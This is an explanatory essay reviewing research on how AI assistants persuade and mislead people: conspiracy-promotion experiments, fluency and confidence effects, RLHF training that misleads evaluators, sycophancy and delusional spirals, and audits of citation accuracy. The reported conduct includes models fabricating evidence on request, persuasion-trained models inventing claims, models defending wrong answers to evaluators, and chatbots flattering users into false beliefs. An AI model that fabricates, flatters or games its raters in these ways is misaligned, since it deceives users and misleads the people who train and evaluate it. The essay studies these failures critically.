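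A better check would compare an argument with what it leaves out. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) does this for groups of language models that discuss a news story. A judge model compares the full list of facts in the article with those that remain after the discussion, and decides whether the shorter list would seriously mislead a reader. Losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could make the remaining facts misleading, even when many are left. Someone reading about the reservoir has no full list, and she would need to look up the missing facts.

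### Which assistants will promote a falsehood

The last step of the hopeful argument is the assumption that the side with better evidence will win when arguments are easy to produce. Whether that holds depends partly on what assistants do when asked to argue for something false. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked leading models from four companies to do this. They left the companies' safeguards in place and told the models they could invent evidence.

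| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. The other three models changed people's beliefs substantially in either direction. When debunking, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

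Among those three, the model with the smallest share of false claims persuaded people most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. A few well-placed inventions may be enough, and more may add little.

Costello and colleagues' results show that a developer can build a capable assistant that mostly won't argue for conspiracy theories, and that most leading developers had not done so in early 2026. An instruction to use only accurate claims is easy to add, but someone who wants to mislead people can leave it out.

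Developers could also make things worse by rewarding persuasion itself. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small open models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another language model played a juror, and the reward depended almost entirely on how much the prosecutor raised the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. When the juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the prosecutors fabricated about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards.

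Logical arguments went with larger shifts in the simulated juror's belief, but so did misrepresentation and false information, and this training rewarded both alike. If real evidence were always the best way to persuade, the models should have learned to rely on it. A simulated juror may be easier to fool than a person, so the result is better evidence of what the training encourages than of what works on people. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty when they told the models which tactics were acceptable and penalised misleading ones.

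### Corrections and public posts

Corrections after a conversation can reverse the false beliefs it produced. When an assistant had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told the person that it had probably given them false information. A second AI with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where people had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%.

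This correction came within minutes, told participants they had been deceived and addressed the specific claims they had read. Few people who encounter a misleading assistant will get one like it. A rebuttal of false claims can also correct less when the assistant misled someone with true ones. Because everyone received the correction straight away, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

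Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share each one. Debunking reduced the percentage who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 points, and increased the percentage who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini promoted the theory, the percentage who would share a supporting post rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance.

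Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Consistent with this, debunking still had the larger effect on posts among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the assistant's side. However, nobody published anything, and it is easier to say you would share a post than to share it under your own name. If people behave the same way on real sites, false theories will spread more slowly than the changes in private belief would suggest. But people who privately come to believe a false theory may also never mention it to a friend who could have corrected them.

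## Fluency, confidence and agreement

Costello and colleagues found that people often rate false arguments as strong. A reader who can't check an answer may rate it as strong because it reads well, is long, sounds confident, or agrees with her. These features are evidence of truth only if true answers have them more often than false ones, and an assistant can give them to both.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

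The *fluency* of a text is how easily people read and understand it. Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in. Repeating a statement makes it easier to take in, and so does printing it in a colour that stands out clearly from the page. The usual explanation is that people notice the ease but not its cause. Ease is usually a rough guide to truth, because familiar statements are easier to read and true statements tend to be more familiar. For example, people name Paris as the capital of France far more often than they name any other city. But ease that comes from the printing or the prose is no evidence that a statement is true.

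Good prose was also once a sign of effort and knowledge. Suppose 60% of people who understood how the liver breaks down hormones could write a clear page about it, and 15% of people who didn't understand it could. Those who understood the subject were four times as likely to be able to write clearly about it, so a clear page was evidence of knowledge. An assistant writes clearly about almost everything, including topics on which it has no information. If 99% of its true answers and 99% of its false ones are clear, clarity is no evidence that an answer is true. Clear prose that a person wrote unaided is still a good sign, but readers often can't tell whether the writer had help.

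Even people looking for errors can end up judging answers by their presentation. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators grade answers from several unnamed models over three rounds. The evaluators often failed to distinguish criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. The researchers changed both the tasks and the grading forms between rounds, so they can't separate the effect of denser tasks from the effects of tiredness or an unfamiliar form.

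### Longer explanations

Length is easier to test because researchers can vary it without changing the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

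To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers took every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one and counted how often the person had given the right one a higher probability of being correct. Guessing scores 50% and perfect judgment 100%. People who read the models' usual explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on the same questions, so the models contained useful information about their own reliability that was missing from the explanations.

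In a second experiment, long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. Replies with no explanation gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People were more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and more confident after a short one than after none. But they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. The extra words raised belief in right and wrong answers about equally.

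Most of these readers knew little about the subjects. When they had to choose an answer themselves, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. By contrast, a pharmacist reading a long answer about St John's wort could probably use the detail to catch a mistake.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern when people made decisions of their own. The 320 participants saw GPT-4o's prediction while predicting whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Those who also saw a neutrally worded explanation followed GPT-4o's prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra agreement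 came when the prediction was wrong. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive didn't increase agreement further, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

An explanation may raise confidence just by being present. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* by having language models, in place of human readers, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks, and a comparison with placebo text showed that the added confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. Models aren't people, so this is weak evidence about Ana. The finding matters more for training, because developers use models to score answers, and a scorer with this weakness could reward padding.

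### A friendly manner and a button for checking

In the experiment on chatty health assistants that McVerry describes, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new product. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer. Some answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, but a chatty manner made even these more convincing. Liao and Sundar think conversation weakens the common suspicion that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

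They also tested ways to restore doubt. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence before they could go on, a third group could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no such tool. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, so the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. They may already have been more suspicious, so the group that had to click is a fairer test of the tool.

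### How sure the assistant sounds

Steyvers and colleagues also told the models how confident to sound. People believed replies that began "I am sure" much more than replies that began "I am somewhat sure", and believed those more than replies that began "I am not sure". This held for all three models and both kinds of question. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own decisions also rose and fell with the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect persisted after people stopped using the system, and telling them immediately whether they had been right only partly reduced it.

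It is reasonable to believe a confident speaker more if she tends to be right when she is confident. Assistants' stated confidence is only loosely related to whether they are right, and a model can give reasons for whatever level of confidence it is told to express. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The model correctly chose velocity. When told to sound sure, it explained that carts that stick together end up moving at the same velocity. When told to sound unsure of the same answer, it wrote just as smoothly that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

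### When training rewards seeming right

Training on people's ratings, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), could make a model's answers look better without making them better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show this happening without anyone designing the training to cause it.

Researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. For each story question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had ten minutes to judge each program. After the training, evaluators approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly any more correct. Wrong answers had become more convincing, and with one version of the training, the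 share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. According to the evaluators' feedback, the story model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

The paper became a well-known illustration of the danger, but its set-up had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the program scoring the story answers was never given the stories. The model being trained was given so little of each story that in 86% to 88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer. When they supplied the full stories in one setting, using a newer model that could process that much text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed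 close to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they re-ran only one of the three settings. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products when companies trained on user feedback. Wen and colleagues seem to have measured training in which neither the model nor its scorer could find out the truth. That is closer to a rater with no medical training comparing two replies about liver enzymes than to a reading test, where the answer is on the page. The corrected experiment suggests that the remedy is to give scorers the means to check answers, since training on the same kind of approval made the model more accurate when they could.

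### What an assistant's agreement is worth

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of the facts. Its effect on belief is easy to calculate.

Suppose Ana is 60% sure that a new medicine is giving her headaches. She tells an assistant this, and it agrees. She thinks it would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 20% of the time if she were wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Her odds therefore rise from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 6, and she is now 86% sure. She adds some detail and the assistant agrees again, raising her odds to 24 and her confidence to 96%. After a third round, her odds are 96 and she is 99% sure.

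If the assistant agrees with everyone, the true ratio is 1 in every round and Ana should still be 60% sure. If 100 people in her position each start out 60% sure of something, and 60 of them are right, then after three rounds all 100 are 99% sure and 40 of them are still wrong.

Ana's second mistake, which would matter even with an honest assistant, was to count three rounds of agreement as three separate pieces of evidence. If the assistant would have repeated its first verdict anyway, the second and third rounds added no evidence, and she should have stopped at 86%.

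Most assistants are presumably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives a verdict that is 80% reliable. It then agrees with 90% of true suggestions and 60% of false ones, a ratio of 1.5, so a single agreement should raise Ana's confidence from 60% to 69%. Its disagreement should change her confidence much more. It disagrees with 10% of true suggestions and 40% of false ones, so her odds should fall to a quarter and her confidence to 27%. Disagreement from an equally reliable assistant with no sycophancy should lower her confidence by the same amount, because automatic agreement never leads to disagreement.

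### How readily assistants agree

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, review several attempts to measure sycophancy about facts. In one, by Wang and colleagues, a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to accept a wrong answer 64% of the time on average, ranging from 47% to 95% across model families. In another, by Fanous and colleagues, models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 15% of cases after the user objected.

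Users also ask assistants whether they behaved well, which they can't look up in a reference book. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A model that had weighed the same story should have agreed with the readers more often than about half the time, even though they are a particular crowd and their vote doesn't settle the moral question. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

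One cause is the human ratings used in training. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can amplify such a preference. Suppose that when an agreeable answer and a correct one conflict, raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The program that learns from their choices will score agreeable answers slightly higher. A model trained hard enough to maximise that score will give the agreeable answer nearly every time.

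In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. A company can evidently notice and act on blatant sycophancy, but milder sycophancy is harder to notice because users like it.

### More certainty without more discovery

A sycophantic assistant can mislead someone who reasons perfectly, provided she doesn't know how it chooses what to tell her. Batista and Griffiths prove a version of this. A user has seen some data, *d*₀, and has a degree of belief in each of several hypotheses. She tells the assistant one of them, picked with a probability equal to her belief in it. The assistant replies with a new example, *d*₁, of the kind she would expect to see if that hypothesis were true. She takes the example for a fair sample of the world and updates her beliefs. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have named and the examples she might have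 received,

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

which means that her average belief in any hypothesis *h* is the same after the reply as before. The examples turn up exactly as often as she already expected, so on average they can't move her towards the truth. But any one user who keeps receiving examples that fit her own hypothesis will become more and more sure of it. A group of such users ends up no better informed and much more certain.

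To see whether people behave this way, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 participants a puzzle based on a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. GPT-5.1 showed them the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked what rule the sequence followed. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, people stated a guess, said how sure they were and saw another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess, or 2, 8, 14, which doesn't.

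| How the assistant chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions, the assistant had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences, chosen without regard to the guess, had a clear advantage. People who saw them found the rule five times as often and lost most of their confidence, because the sequences kept contradicting their guesses. Among people shown sequences chosen to contradict their guesses, 14.1% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those shown confirming sequences. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that being contradicted helps people find the answer.

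The uninstructed assistant may have taken a stated guess as a request to test it, and shown a sequence that fitted, rather than trying to flatter anyone. Every sequence it showed was also a correct example of the rule. The puzzle was abstract and little depended on it, so someone with a strong political opinion might react differently. But people often ask assistants about half-formed ideas, and then a helpful search for supporting examples does the same damage as flattery.

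### A flatterer that only tells the truth

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations, with a program in place of the user. The simulated user starts out undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation, they are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion and the chatbot mentions one of two facts from the day's news. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary.

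At first the user believes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs to hear at least 12 more reports for it than against it. This happens less than 1% of the time with an impartial chatbot, but half the time with one that is sycophantic in every reply, because she drifts towards whichever opinion she happened to voice early on. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic in one reply out of ten misleads significantly more users than an impartial one.

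Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from making anything up. Users became convinced of falsehoods less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, because choosing between two true facts is enough to bias the evidence they see. When a user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but flattering chatbot can do so unless both facts count against the opinion, which raises the figure to 64%. With five facts to choose from, the figure would be 92%, and a real assistant that can search the web has far more than five.

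In the last version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as the conversation goes on. This protected her well. When the chatbot flattered her in most of its replies, she noticed and stopped relying on what it said. But a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled more users than an impartial one did. For these warned users, a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things was more dangerous than one that made things up, because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

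The danger to warned users was necessarily small, because someone who reasons perfectly from a correct picture of her source is well calibrated. Across all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible, she can end up 99% sure of a falsehood only about 1% of the time. The alarming rates come from users who wrongly trust the chatbot to be impartial, so the phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title describes them a little too favorably. Real people are worse off than the warned user in that nobody gives them an exact description of how their assistant flatters, but better off in that they can ask someone else.

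### Conversations that spiral

Some people become convinced of extraordinary things in long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300. Another man, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but carried on anyway, so suspicion alone didn't protect them the way it protects the warned user in the simulation.

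The replies in such conversations can go far beyond ordinary politeness. In the chat logs examined for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In one, the chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The chatbots often restated what the person had said, extended it and called it important. The person then had a bolder version of the idea to react to, one that seemed to come from an independent source.

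*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines whether chatbots and users influence each other. In its logs, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users'. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the sequence of messages significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This result is consistent with the feedback loop in the simulations, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the beliefs. Both sets of logs come from conversations in which something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how common such conversations are.

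### Flattery in ordinary disputes

Far more people will ask an assistant about a quarrel with a friend than about the nature of the universe. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the Reddit forum had voted against in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight turns.

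People who received the sycophantic advice felt more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both differences were smallest for the real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views about them. No experiment included a group that got no advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical replies lowering people's opinion of their own conduct.

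Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from a person made a significant difference to these judgments. Liao and Sundar did find that style affected credibility, but for health claims that most people couldn't judge for themselves. Someone deciding whether she treated a friend badly knows the friend and the quarrel, so she may care more about the verdict than its tone. In the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, the sycophantic assistant was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

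People rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Batista and Griffiths report similar results from Rathje and colleagues (2025). After brief conversations with a sycophantic assistant, participants in that study held more extreme attitudes, were more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Rathje and colleagues call the result a "perverse incentive" because people prefer the systems that distort their judgment. A company that measures success by ratings and return visits will therefore tend to see sycophancy as an improvement.

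### When clarity, doubt and agreement help

Making assistants write badly wouldn't solve the problem, because people would believe true and false answers alike less often and learn less from both. If the explanation about liver enzymes had been muddled, Ana might have missed a true warning or not known what to check. Explanations can also help people assess their own judgment. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which people became better at knowing when to hand a decision to an AI system, because its explanations showed where its reasoning differed from theirs.

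Stated doubt can also help people judge an assistant's answers, if it appears when the model's confidence is low. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their second experiment, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these cases people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong. No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the analysis simulates the benefit rather than testing it directly. People might do even better with such an assistant once they learned that its stated doubts reflected low confidence.

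An assistant's agreement is useful when it would have disagreed with a wrong suggestion, and a user can sometimes test whether it would. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot is likely to reply affirmatively both to someone who asks if films are getting longer and to someone who asks if they are getting shorter. Ana could ask about her headaches in two separate conversations, suggesting in one that the medicine is the cause and in the other that it isn't. If the assistant agrees both times, she knows to ask someone else, because neither answer is evidence about the cause.

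## Provenance: tracing a claim to its evidence

Ana can also test an answer by finding out where it came from. The *provenance* of a claim is the traceable path from the claim back to the evidence or source it rests on. The warning about St John's wort might have started with a trial in which researchers measured hormone levels in women taking the herb with the pill. A drug regulator then reviewed the trial and put a warning in the official leaflet, a health website summarised the leaflet, and the assistant drew on the website. Somebody could have made a mistake at any of these steps, and Ana could check any of them.

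Once Ana knows the path from a claim back to its evidence, she knows whose competence and motives the claim depends on, and she can judge those much as she would judge a speaker's. A clear path doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, because it may lead back to a badly run trial, and a rumour of unknown origin may be right.

### Four kinds of provenance

People use "provenance" to mean several things, which don't always coincide. One is the citation, which in an assistant's answer is usually a link beside a sentence. Another is the source that actually led the model to write the sentence. When the model answers from its weights, people may mean the training text it learned the fact from. The word can also mean a label on a file, such as a hidden mark showing that a program made a picture.

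| Kind of provenance | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Citation beside a claim | Where a reader can try to check the claim | Whether the page supports the claim, and whether the model used the page |
| Source the model used | What the answer depended on | Whether the source is right |
| Training text behind a remembered fact | Where the model could have learned the fact | Which passages made the difference, and whether they were right |
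| Label on a file | Which person, company or program made the file | Whether the content is true |

Training text is the hardest of these to trace. A common fact usually appears in many training documents, and training combines their effects in a single set of weights. Someone with access to the training text can search it for passages that match an answer. A match shows that the model could have learned the fact there, but the model might have given the same answer without that passage. Ana can't run such a search, because the companies behind the leading assistants don't publish their training text. If she asks the assistant where it learned something, the reply is also generated text and may name a source that doesn't exist.

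### How testers score citations

To score an answer's citations, testers split the answer into separate claims and read the cited pages. Suppose an answer about St John's wort contains ten claims, eight with one citation each and two with none. The testers find that six of the eight citations support their claim. Researchers often call the share of claims that have support *citation recall*, which here is 6 of 10, or 60%. They often call the share of citations that support their claim *citation precision*, which here is 6 of 8, or 75%.

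Testers need both figures because a developer could improve either one without making the answer much better. If the assistant dropped the two bad links, all its remaining citations would be good, but still only 60% of its claims would have support. If it attached five extra pages to every claim, more claims would probably have support, but many of the new links would be irrelevant and Ana would have far more to read.

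The result also depends on which pages the testers count. A strict tester compares each claim only with the page linked beside it, while a lenient one checks it against every page cited anywhere in the answer. If three of the four unsupported claims appear on pages that the assistant cited for something else, the lenient tester would find support for nine claims out of ten. Different testers could truthfully report 60%, 75% or 90% for this answer.

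All three figures measure whether an answer agrees with some web pages, not whether it is true. A claim that repeats a page's mistake counts as supported, and a true claim with no link counts as unsupported.

### Citations that fit by coincidence

A cited page can support a claim without being where the model got it. The model may write a claim it learned in training, then link to a page that happens to agree. A developer can also build a system that writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages. Or the model may read five pages, take the claim from one and cite another that also supports it. In each case, the citation would pass a test of whether the page supports the claim.

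Testers can check for this by giving the assistant an altered copy of the page, which says the herb is safe to take with the pill instead of warning against it. If the answer changes to match, it depended on the page. If the assistant still warns Ana and cites the page, the warning came from somewhere else. The test isn't perfect, because a good assistant might have used the original page but reject the altered one for contradicting everything else it has on the subject.

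How the assistant arrived at the claim matters little if Ana opens the link and reads the regulator's warning, but it matters more if she takes an unopened link as a sign that the claim is true. The web contains pages that support many false claims. Suppose an assistant writes its answers first and then searches for pages to fit them, and it can find one for 95% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. An unopened link then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise Ana's confidence in the claim from 50% to 61%. A link from an assistant that read reliable pages first and wrote only what they contained would be much stronger evidence, but the two links would look the same on her screen.

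If the regulator later changes its advice, an assistant that works from the leaflet will change its answer, while one that works from its weights may keep giving the old advice with a link to the new leaflet.

### Early audits of news answers

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tested whether AI search tools could identify where a piece of text came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the test. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked eight tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

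The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. They seldom declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The tools fabricated some links, and others led to syndicated or copied versions of the article. Licensing deals between publishers and the AI companies didn't guarantee correct citations.

Few people paste in an excerpt and ask for its source, so the error rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study that was closer to normal use. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31%. Developers have since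 replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are useful mainly as a baseline.

### How well Google's overviews match their sources

The largest recent audit is of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into claims, compared 98,020 of those claims with the full text of the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels.

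| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim, and what the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A page reports this directly. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. The pages give only the previous year's finishing time and the usual length. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One page dates it to 2023 and another to 2024. |
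| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The pages describe a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. No page mentions AXS. |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels, which together cover 11.0% of claims, as unsupported. Most of these claims are missing from the cited pages rather than contradicted by them, so some are probably true.

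The real share of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media or video sites, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cite them, the overall figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. Overviews about the weather appeared to do very badly, probably because the forecasts had changed. The labels seem sound, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

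Of all the claims, 11% were unsupported, and most overviews contained at least one. The average overview made about 13 claims, and 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. If the unsupported claims had been spread at random, only about 22% of overviews of that length would have had none, so they must cluster in some overviews.

An audit of health questions found much weaker support. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI systems. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. They estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who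 had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that none of the cited pages contained.

Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health, so the two audits differ by 38 percentage points on what looks like the same subject. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Xu and colleagues used the lenient rule, accepting support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages cited for each statement. Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single facts. If a sentence contains three facts and the page supports only two, that method counts two successes and one failure, but testers who judge the whole sentence may count it as a failure.

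The questions also differed. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a person's circumstances, while most of the trending searches were only a few words long. Only 74 of the overviews in the earlier audit concerned health. The program that judged support in the later audit was also too strict. It disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the humans had found support that it missed. The 56.7% estimate already corrects for these errors, so they can't explain the remaining gap. Ana's short, common question about the herb is more like those in the earlier audit, but adding her other medicines and a liver condition would make it more like those in the later one.

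Agnoli and colleagues sorted the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do. Overviews for high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies, were the most likely to lack citations, even though readers would probably want them most there. Of these overviews, 17.6% cited no source, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

The later audit also examined whether well-supported answers were more accurate. A language model graded the overviews using a marking scheme that physicians had written for each question. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements. An overview can faithfully repeat a poor page, or give correct advice that none of its cited pages mention. A high support score is therefore a poor reason to think that an answer is true, though a better reason to think that readers can check it by opening the links.

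In the two audits, overviews' sources looked better or worse depending on which search results they were compared with. Agnoli and colleagues compared the cited pages with the top five ordinary search results and found that the cited pages scored lower on four of six measures of credibility. Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sites. Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results as a whole. That advantage disappeared when they compared overviews with only the top five results, and the top three were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources. So overviews may give slightly worse sources to people who used to read only the first few results, and better ones to people who used to read the whole page.

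### Partisan sites posing as local news

A page can support a claim and still be a bad source, because its publisher may be hiding a motive. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in *Politico* of chatbots' answers about elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with prompts involving twelve partisan sites that looked like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source mentioned in the wording.

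The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so those rates represent 17 and 7 answers, and a slightly different set of questions could easily have changed the order of the chatbots in between. The prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had already picked out, so the overall rate of 48.2% is probably much higher than the rate for election questions in general. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more during the period, which may explain the difference without any political preference in the models. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

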